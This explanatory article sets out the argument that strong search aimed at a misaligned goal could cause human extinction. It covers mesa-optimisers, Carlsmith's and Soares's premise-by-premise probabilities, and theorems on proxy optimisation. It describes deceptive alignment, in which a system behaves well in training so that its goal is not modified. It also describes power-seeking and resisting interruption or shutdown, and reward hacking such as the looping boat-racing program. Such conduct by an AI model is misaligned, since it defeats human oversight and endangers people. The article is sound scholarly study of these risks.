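# Stochastic search and the claim that misaligned optimisation could end humanity: the argument's structure and its weak points

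## Search, objectives and the fear of what strong search will find

Stochastic search is a family of computer procedures that use chance to look for good solutions to a problem. They generate candidates, score each one on a measure called the objective, and use the scores to decide what to keep or try next. Engineers use stochastic search to design circuits, schedule deliveries and train nearly every modern artificial intelligence (AI) system, including the language models behind chatbots. It is convenient because the person running it only needs to be able to tell a better solution from a worse one, not know how to solve the problem. A long-standing worry about AI starts from the same fact, because people may not have foreseen a solution they did not write.

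### Searching for a high score

A van leaves a depot with ten parcels for ten addresses, which it can visit in 3,628,800 different orders. The objective is a short route, so shorter routes score higher. The simplest search, random sampling, shuffles the list of addresses, measures the resulting route, and repeats this a fixed number of times, keeping the shortest route it finds. Each try is independent of the others, which makes the method easy to analyse but inefficient.

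An evolutionary algorithm is modelled on natural selection and makes use of earlier tries. It starts with a batch of random routes and replaces the longer ones with altered copies of the shorter ones, perhaps with two stops swapped or parts of two routes spliced together. Many rounds of this usually produce a shorter route than random sampling would for the same number of measurements.

Stochastic gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, which is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights. At each step, the procedure measures the network's error on a small random sample of training examples and uses calculus to work out how a tiny change in each weight would affect that error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats with fresh examples.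 The starting weights and the choice of examples are random.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. The van's policy might choose a turning at every junction based on the traffic and the parcels left. The system acts and receives a numerical reward from time to time, such as one point for each parcel delivered, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The objective is usually the expected return, which is the total reward the policy collects on average. The policy is often a neural network, which gradient descent adjusts.

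### Optimisation pressure in bits

Some searches select much more strongly than others. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on the difference. Count the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the search reached, compare that with the number of all possible outcomes, and take a logarithm to base 2:

bits = log₂ (all candidates ÷ candidates at least as good as the one chosen)

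Each extra bit of optimisation halves the set of candidates that would have done at least as well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone achieving the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the result counts as 2 bits.

The best of 1,024 random candidates typically ranks in about the top thousandth of all candidates. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, keeping that candidate applies about 10 bits of optimisation pressure. In the van's case, about 3,500 of the 3.6 million orders would be as short or shorter. Finding the single shortest order would take 21.8 bits, the maximum for this problem.

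Random sampling quickly becomes infeasible because each extra bit doubles the number of samples needed. Reaching 20 bits takes about a million samples, and reaching 100 bits takes about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could get through. Evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent reach much rarer candidates by exploiting the fact that a small change to a good candidate often gives another good one.

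Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the formula ignores the number of trials and the effort spent, and that it seems to depend mostly on the size of the space. Both points are fair. The figure also depends on the choice of unselected baseline, which is obvious for shuffled addresses but much less so for the weights of a neural network. Nor does it show what kind of thing the candidates are. For example, twenty bits of optimisation pressure on delivery routes still produce a good delivery route, however rare.

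### Searching for plans and searching for planners

A dispatcher could search over computer programs instead of routes, scoring each program by how short its routes are over many days of deliveries. The winning program would then plan a new route every morning. It might use a rule of thumb, such as always driving to the nearest remaining address, or it might search through possible routes. In the second case there would be two searches, the dispatcher's search over programs and the winning program's own search over routes.

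Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied the vocabulary that most later writers on this topic use, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define a system as an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent and route-planning algorithms meet this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues do not count ordinary image-classifying networks as optimisers either.

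Training can in principle produce a network that does search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the training procedure the base optimiser. The base objective is the score that developers choose for training. The mesa-objective is what the network's own search uses to score its options. Developers do not choose the mesa-objective directly; it is one that happened to go with good performance during training.

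Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and nothing in training distinguishes them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk competently to a red object. It would still be skilled at navigating mazes, but it would be pursuing a different goal from the one the reward expressed. The example only illustrates a possibility, and they concede that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood. They also leave open whether a system needs internal search to have a coherent goal. The broader term "learned goal" does not assume that it does. It means what a trained system in fact pursues, by whatever internal means, which may differ from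 the training objective.

A second mismatch between goals can arise before training begins. The dispatcher who scores routes by length also wants the frozen food to arrive frozen and the van to reach one customer before she leaves for work. Route length is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for everything the dispatcher wants but matches it only in part. Objectives simple enough for a computer to score are nearly always proxies to some degree.

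Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. It can arise because the developers chose a poor proxy, or because training on a good objective produced a goal that matched it only on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for matching the training objective to the developers' intentions, and "inner alignment" for matching a mesa-optimiser's objective to the training objective.

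### From Ashby's amplifier to Bostrom's tools

The idea that a search could outdo the people who set it up began as a hope. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the post-war study of control in machines and living things. His best-known invention, the homeostat, was built from military surplus parts, and its only function was to regain its balance after a disturbance. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes four connected units, each with a vane that swung in a trough of water. When somebody pushed a vane out of position, the units tried feedback settings from a random table until they found a combination that brought all the vanes to rest. This random search in hardware seemed purposeful to an onlooker.

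Ashby drew the general lesson in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), arguing that answers are easy to produce because any random sequence contains all of them if it is long enough. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, produce a short trigonometric identity more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every false variation of it, so solving a problem means selecting the right answer from the rest. Ashby thought that people could amplify selection much as a steam engine amplifies muscle.

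Ashby's example was a man who hesitates between the only two plumbers he knows. Choosing one is a 1-bit selection, but it leads his secretary to find that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. Ashby gave the same answer to the critic who says that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. The designer selects the thing that does the selecting, and its selection can be much larger than the designer's. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* makes the same point with chess. A computer that only looks up the good moves its programmer listed can play no better than the programmer, but one that computes more alternatives and remembers its successes and failures can play better.

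Ashby imagined the designer of his machine asking for a social organisation that would stay stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income above £500 a year for every family. The machine, coupled to the economy or to a model of it, would reject one state after another until all three conditions held.

Ashby took most seriously the objection that search would take too long. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, testing every combination would take many times the age of the universe. If the components are independent, 100,000 tests are enough, which at one test a second take little more than a day. Ashby expected real problems to fall between these extremes, because the world is full of separable parts and smooth relationships. Gradient descent now relies on that smoothness. He did not discuss what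 else might be true of a society that met his three conditions, which capture very little of what people want from a society.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who named cybernetics, noted that learning programs could already beat their programmers at checkers after ten to twenty hours of play. He then imagined a similar machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country. Wiener added that machines work faster than people can follow, so an operator may learn too late that a machine should be switched off. He concluded that anyone who uses such a machine should first make certain that the goal they give it is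 the one they actually hold, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the discussion that bears most directly on search. One chapter considers the proposal to build very capable AI as a tool, like a flight control system, and not as an agent with its own aims. Bostrom doubted that the distinction would hold up. Ordinary software is safe largely because it can do so little, and programmers can write it step by step only when they understand the task. For harder tasks, they would state a formal criterion of success and have the machine search for something that met it. Bostrom thought a sufficiently powerful search of this kind could go wrong in two ways.

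The solution itself might be radically unintended, satisfying the criterion as written but wrecking what the criterion's author cared about, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. Bostrom argues that preventing the machine from acting would not remove this danger, because a person who asks it for a plan and then carries it out can bring about the same result. His smaller examples include electronic circuits that an evolutionary algorithm designed and that worked in ways no engineer expected.

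Trouble could also arise while the search was still running. A sophisticated search has to plan its own work by deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to spend its computing time. A plan that raised the chance of finding a solution might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the search, and software that carried out such a plan would be behaving as an agent although nobody had designed one. The mesa-optimiser described by Hubinger and colleagues is a related idea, but its planning happens inside the network that training produces, whereas Bostrom was concerned with the search itself. He thought it might be safer to build an agent on purpose, with its goals in a known place where people could inspect them.

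Bostrom wrote that the search processes of 2014 were harmless because they were too weak to find a plan for taking over the world. A machine would probably need a picture of the world about as rich as an ordinary adult's to find one. Extra computing power alone would not get those algorithms that far, because the number of combinations to examine grows too fast.

These writings led to the claim that a strong enough search, directed at a goal even slightly different from what people want, will find ways of acting on the world that people cannot foresee or counter, and that the result would be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The claim rests on six separate premises.

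## The argument set out premise by premise

In order, the six premises are:

1. Capability: search becomes strong enough to find plans that people can neither foresee nor counter.
2. Reach: what the search finds acts on the open world and not only inside its task.
3. Mismatch: the goal pursued differs from what people want.
4. Extremity: pursuing that goal hard ruins what it leaves out, or rewards taking power from people.
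5. Success: human resistance and safeguards fail.
6. Finality: the result is extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If Capability is false, people see the bad plan coming or can stop it, and a misdirected search is an ordinary engineering fault. If Reach is false, the search may find something astonishing, but only a chess move or a delivery route. Bostrom's warning applies here, since a person who carries out a printed plan supplies the reach. If Mismatch is false, a stronger search gets people more of what they want. If Extremity is false, a slightly wrong goal gives a slightly worse result, such as ice cream delivered a little soft. If Success is false, there is an accident, possibly a terrible one, and people regain control of the system. If only Finality is false, humanity suffers a disaster and recovers.

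However, the conclusion follows if all six premises hold for just one system, so the argument fails only if every system that anyone builds violates at least one of them. A laboratory that keeps its own model off the internet has not refuted Reach if a rival connects a similar one.

Capability and Success are separate premises, even though a plan that people cannot counter would seem to succeed by definition. Capability concerns only what a search could find, whereas Success concerns an actual contest, in which a system might not use such a plan and the defenders might have AI systems of their own.

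In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers or a ban on research could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. If neither does, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that aim to destroy it. In terms of the six premises, barriers and bans defeat Capability, benign goals defeat Mismatch or Extremity, and detecting and disabling dangerous systems defeats Success.

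Refuting a premise defeats only this argument, and AI might still end humanity in other ways. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI takes control with goals that fit human welfare, and doom follows anyway. For instance, rapid growth might cause severe climate change, and the AI might resist when people need to change course. That looks like a Mismatch that arises late. Deliberate misuse is a clearer exception, because a system that does exactly what its user wants could carry out a massacre if the user wanted one.

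### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

People may write down the wrong objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of what happens then in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of several variables but the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got what he asked for and not what he wanted.

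The extremes come from trade-offs. Suppose the delivery van has 100 units of power to divide between speed, s, and refrigeration, r, so that s + r = 100. If the objective is speed alone, the best score is at s = 100, which leaves r = 0. The refrigerator is switched off completely, even though the objective does not mention frozen food, because any power it draws reduces speed. Now suppose the objective is only to arrive by noon, which takes a speed of at least 60. Every split with r between 0 and 40 then scores equally well, so the objective does not favour r = 0.

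*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that Russell's statement is not obviously true. It suggests that the statement probably holds when a system drives the variables in its objective to values that would never occur naturally, but may not when those variables need only reach plausible values. So the "often" in Russell's sentence matters. Theorists have since proved versions of the claim under stated conditions, and AI researchers have answered a survey question about it.

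Even with a perfect objective, training could instil a goal that nobody specified, as with the maze agent that went for red things instead of doors. Hubinger and colleagues set out this other route in 2019. They call a mesa-optimiser robustly aligned if its goal also fits the training objective in new situations, and pseudo-aligned if it only appears to fit on the training data.

The most troubling case they describe is deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different goal behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal. This requires that the system's goal extend beyond the current training step, that the system understand that a training process is selecting it and roughly for what, and that it expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Deceptive alignment can arise even if the training objective is written correctly.

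Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example of each route. Developers rewarded a boat-racing program for points, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another program, trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, learned to pick up shields. It kept doing so even where there were no monsters and collecting shields was a waste of effort.

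The two routes do not support Extremity equally well. Russell's reasoning applies to a system that maximises a written objective. A trained network may have something closer to a bundle of habits, like the shield collecting, and it does not follow that such a network will push anything to an extreme. An argument that takes Mismatch from learned goals and Extremity from Russell must therefore also show that the system pursues its learned goal hard. Bales and colleagues report a related objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which human intentions and training methods will constrain, and not on what is true of goals in general.

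### Carlsmith's premises and their product

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to put numbers on an argument like this. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion ("advanced capability"), make and carry out plans based on models of the world ("agentic planning"), and have models that are reasonably accurate about what gaining power would achieve ("strategic awareness").

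Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

| Carlsmith's premise | Nearest of the six premises | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | Capability | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Reach | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | Mismatch | 40% | 20.8% |
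| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | Reach, Extremity | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Success, Finality | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | No counterpart | 95% | 5.1% |

The two arguments match only loosely in places. Carlsmith considers only power-seeking, which is half of Extremity, and leaves out systems that ruin things without seeking power. His final premise is the value judgement that losing power would drastically reduce how good humanity's future could be. The six-premise argument ends at the loss of control, so it does not need that judgement.

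The two estimates of 40 per cent lower the product most. One of them concerns the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build, especially when developers search for systems that do well on a measurable test without understanding or directly controlling the systems' objectives. But his premise requires less than full alignment, because a system only has to behave acceptably in the circumstances it actually meets. Training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of this. Testing should expose many failures unless the system deceives its testers, and Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would be.

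Developers could still be tempted to deploy the riskier system if the safer one is less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that some techniques for making AI systems accept being switched off have a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the systems much less useful.

The argument also requires the damage to grow until humans lose all power. Carlsmith noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from that. He expected serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, though he thought these might well prove inadequate.

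Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable". His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations were foremost in his mind. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent, in a brief note that gave no new numbers for the separate premises. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain, and keeps his original numbers for the other four, gets 9.9 per cent.

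### Why Bensinger's conclusion is so much darker

Rob Bensinger wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for the case as explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group most closely associated with Yudkowsky. His argument is about "STEM-level" artificial general intelligence, which means AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about the hard sciences as well as humans do.

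Three of his five premises describe what will happen by default, without a breakthrough in alignment:

- STEM-level systems that understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can. This is a strong form of Extremity.
- Such systems will not value human survival for its own sake, which is Mismatch.
- Developers will scale early systems up until they are able to kill everyone, unless global coordination prevents it. This covers Capability and Reach and most of Success.

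A further premise is that breakthroughs in alignment or coordination very probably will not arrive in time. The remaining one ties the others together: if they hold, ruin is very likely. Bensinger concludes that systems built within five years of the invention of STEM-level AI will very likely kill everyone. He gives no probability for any premise, and says that people who expect ruin really do so because of many separate lines of evidence and not because of a neat deduction. (One of those lines, that most plans for doing something very hard are dangerous in themselves, is a separate argument.)

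Bensinger assumes the technology will be invented and Carlsmith does not, but this explains little of the gap between their conclusions. Dividing out the 65 per cent probability Carlsmith gives to its invention raises his overall estimate only from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent.

Figures from Bensinger's colleague Nate Soares help show where the rest of the disagreement lies. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) gave off-the-cuff probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises of 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. He differs most from Carlsmith on Mismatch, which concerns how hard alignment is (90 per cent against 40), and Success, which concerns whether power-seeking would grow into total loss of human power (95 against 40). Replacing only those two of Carlsmith's numbers with Soares's raises the product from 5 to 27 per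 cent, while replacing only the other four raises it to 13. The disagreement is therefore mostly about Mismatch and Success, though the split is rough because Soares had in mind a somewhat different and scarier class of system than Carlsmith's APS systems.

On Mismatch, Bensinger thinks that developers need to instil only the part of human morality that would prevent catastrophe, but that even this is out of reach for the first such systems, because a powerful system could cause disaster in many ways and developers would have to rule out all of them. In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith gave some weight to a much simpler possibility, that "maybe they just do what you train them to do".

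The main dispute over Success is whether the world would get a useful warning. Soares thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so AI progress might skip that range of capability. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, as he thought they were wasting the lesson of the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example "fairly compelling" but pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb large computing centres. Soares allowed that such an event might change minds, but thought it unlikely that a disaster would fall within so narrow a range.

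### Whether multiplying drags the answer down

Soares also suspected that the method had produced Carlsmith's low number, because people like to sound reasonably uncertain and so tend to give each step a probability near 50 per cent. Multiplying n such probabilities gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them.

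Yudkowsky had named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His leading example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance. Once Trump had cleared four, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, while the prediction-market figure was 74 per cent. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three-part diagnosis. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same end. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

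Failing to update on the earlier premises can cause a very large error. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is "hard", in which case each of six premises independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, or "easy", in which case each has a 30 per cent chance. Each premise considered alone has a 60 per cent chance, and multiplying these chances gives 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent. But the chance that all six hold is actually ½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶, or about 27 per cent. Each premise that turns out true is evidence for the hard world, so the probability of the last premise, given the other five, is about 90 per cent rather than 60.

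Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman agreed that this kind of updating is hard and that the difficulty is a reason to take such predictions less seriously, but he still thought that working through the steps was better than guessing the total. He pointed out that businesses use this method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and that they do better than they would by guessing the overall rate.

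Carlsmith countered that some arguments do have many parts that must all be true. For example, the chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery should be tiny. He thought that if a common factor links the premises, the argument should state it as a separate premise. He doubted that the technical difficulty of alignment had much to do with when powerful AI would arrive.

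The published numbers allow a partial test of whether the number of steps drove Carlsmith's estimate. If it did, a shorter version of the argument should give a higher estimate. Carlsmith's appendix condenses the argument to three premises at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and the product is again about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep the versions consistent. Soares put 85, 95 and 95 per cent on the same three premises, which gives 77 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for his six-step version. His two estimates differ by 8 percentage points, while his six-step estimate is 64 points higher than Carlsmith's. Most of that gap looks like a real disagreement about AI rather than an effect of the arithmetic.

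The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Soares suggested that survival might itself require several things at once, such as 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50, 75 and 60 per cent, multiplying them gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive even if not all three conditions were met.

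The same dispute has returned over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6 per cent risk from misaligned AI, stressing that each probability assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that stating this assumption does not ensure that the estimates are adjusted enough for it. He gave a deliberately silly example of how the choice of stages can raise the risk: if humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance of doom is 63 per cent. He also listed paths to doom that the blogger's stages leave out, including a single rogue system in a world of well-behaved ones and a slow loss of human influence to AI competitors.

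Carlsmith accepted the point about missing paths and described estimates from his premises as lower bounds. The critics give a reason to raise a premise's probability when an earlier premise makes it more likely, but someone still has to show that the link exists. An estimate of 90 per cent for Mismatch or Success needs evidence, just as an estimate of 40 per cent does.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

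Most kinds of evidence bear on only one or two of the premises, and every kind leaves something open.

| Kind of evidence | Premises it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems on maximising an imperfect objective | Extremity, given Mismatch | Whether real systems meet the theorems' assumptions |
| Theorems on whether most goals reward gaining power | Extremity | Which goals training actually produces |
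| Counting arguments about possible plans and goals | Mismatch, Extremity | How strongly training favours some plans and goals over others |
| Natural selection as a precedent | Capability, Mismatch | Whether a process that people design and monitor would go the same way |
| Experiments with search confined to a task | Capability on a small scale, Mismatch | Reach |
| Experiments on whether learned cheating spreads | Mismatch, Reach | Whether the effect lasts in stronger systems and outside the laboratory |
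| Observed incidents and cheating rates | Reach, Mismatch, Success on a small scale | Finality, and Success against a much stronger system |
| Scenario analysis | Success, Finality | How probable each scenario is |
| Surveys and forecasts of experts | All six, usually as one overall probability | Which premise a respondent doubts, and whether the respondent is right |

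## Theorems on maximising an imperfect objective

An objective that counted only speed took all the power away from the delivery van's refrigerator. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the same thing happens in a much wider class of cases. Russell claimed only that it happens often, but the theorem shows that it always happens under stated conditions. The theorem is the closest thing to a proof of Extremity, the premise that pursuing a wrong goal hard ruins what the goal leaves out.

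### What happens to an omitted attribute

The model describes the world as a list of numerical attributes that people would like to be higher. A robot receives an objective that rises with some of these attributes and ignores the rest. All the attributes share a limited resource, so raising one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The theorem is that if the robot's changes to the world settle on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. For the proof, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the robot's score, and spending those resources on an attribute in the objective would raise the score, so the robot would not have stopped at that state.

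Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a service that recommends videos or articles. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of what it shows and the well-being of its community, and the overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the service starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. An optimiser that counts only revenue and engagement may at first raise the total, which reaches 20 when all four attributes stand at 5. But its own score is then only 10, so it continues until the attributes are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Its score and the total are now both 14.1, so the total is lower than at the start. Experimenters have since measured the same rise and fall in trained systems.

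A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argued that the first of these conditions is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In Neth's example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, but the objective counts only happiness. Maximising it leaves happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, which is a loss if the world started with 3 of each but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes every scale of value that has a minimum, although maximising a proxy can do harm on those scales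 too.

Neth suggests a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute omitted from the objective is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, maximising the objective must eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. Human survival is an obvious candidate, since hardly anyone would accept a world without people in exchange for more of something else. The argument would still require that the objective omit survival altogether, and that keeping people alive use up something that could otherwise help maximise the objective. It also concerns only the end state of a completed optimisation, and Neth notes that the theorem does not show how long reaching that state takes.

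### Objectives that leave nothing out

Neth points out that a real proxy might include every attribute people care about but combine them too crudely, for instance by adding two numbers that should have different weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not apply to such a proxy, because the proxy omits nothing.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection by considering objectives that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rate. Suppose people value 2a + b, the objective is a + 2b, and a and b must satisfy a² + b² ≤ 100. The best attainable value is 22.4, but maximising the wrong objective yields only 17.9. Maximising a + b instead yields 21.2, a loss of only 5 per cent.

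Much larger losses are possible. Cross and colleagues consider the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would hate some state on the frontier, then there is an objective that rises with every attribute and still drives the world to that state. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and its learned objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings of the two, the best plan is to serve as many cheap meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing.

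This answers Neth's objection with a weaker result than the original. Every objective that omits an attribute drives that attribute to its minimum, but when only the weights are wrong, the theorem shows just that some objectives do badly. The damage is also limited, because the optimiser always ends on the frontier. With the limit a² + b² ≤ 100, the worst frontier state is worth 10 to people, and the worst possible state is worth 0. Cross and colleagues concede that a frontier containing the worst possible state is "not terribly natural".

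An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that moves between an ordinary state worth 0, a means worth −1 per step, and a goal worth a large amount M. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in the ordinary state. If the objective mistakenly gives the means a small reward of M/20 per step, staying there forever earns a higher average score than going on to the goal. The agent then actually loses 1 at every step, which is worse than never leaving the ordinary state.

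### A railway junction under rising pressure

Cross and colleagues also consider objectives that are almost entirely correct. In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction, and each switch can send one train straight on or make it turn. If both trains turn, they crash. The objective matches human values in all of the four states except the crash.

| State | Human value | Objective |
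|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

They model a search of adjustable strength with what they call a Boltzmann optimiser. It starts with a probability p(x) for each state x and multiplies it by e^(k × g(x)), where g(x) is the state's score on the objective and k is the optimisation pressure. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as k grows they concentrate on the highest-scoring state.

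If all four states start out equally likely, the expected human value falls as soon as the pressure rises. But this result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. The last column repeats the calculation with a starting probability of one in a million for the crash and the rest split equally among the other three states.

| Pressure k | Expected human value, even start | Expected human value, crash one in a million |
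|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.84 |
| 150 | under 0.001 | 0.08 |

When the crash is rare at first, more optimisation pressure helps for a long time and then suddenly does severe harm. Someone who watched the junction up to k = 50 would have seen only improvement.

Testing an objective in advance is hard because one wrong state can make it catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, the only test sure to exclude every catastrophic objective is one that allows no errors at all. For a junction with 20 switches, that means checking more than a million states. The problem is worse in a world that varies continuously. However small an error the test allows, some objective will pass and still lead to the worst possible state, because it can match human values everywhere except for a thin spike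 at that state.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. In their model, the designer fixes an objective that scores outcomes, without knowing exactly what environment the agent will face. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

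Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The upper benchmark is the expected value to people of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of human wishes. Such a policy is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. The lower benchmark is the value people get when a superintelligent agent fully optimises an objective unrelated to what they want. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues assume that this is far worse than the fallen robot, and they call performance catastrophic when it drops below a threshold set somewhere between the two benchmarks.

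Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must carry about human preferences:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ p) × [t log₂(t ÷ b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − b))]

Here t is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average value from optimising an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. The attainability p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

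The part in square brackets grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. That outcome may be impossible in the agent's environment, so the agent needs a second choice, a third and so on. On average it has to go through about 1/p safe outcomes before it reaches one it can bring about.

With t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bracket is 2.33 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. This is less than a typical phone photograph. Lowering b has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. Even at b = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the minimum is only about 21 megabytes. Lowering the attainability p has a much stronger effect. With b = 0.01 and p equal to one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes.

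Marklund and colleagues get far larger figures in their example of a coding agent that maintains software. In it, each outcome is a whole future record of requests, data and test logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes to fall back on. If picking out a safe outcome took one terabyte and attainability were one in a million, the minimum would be about half a million terabytes.

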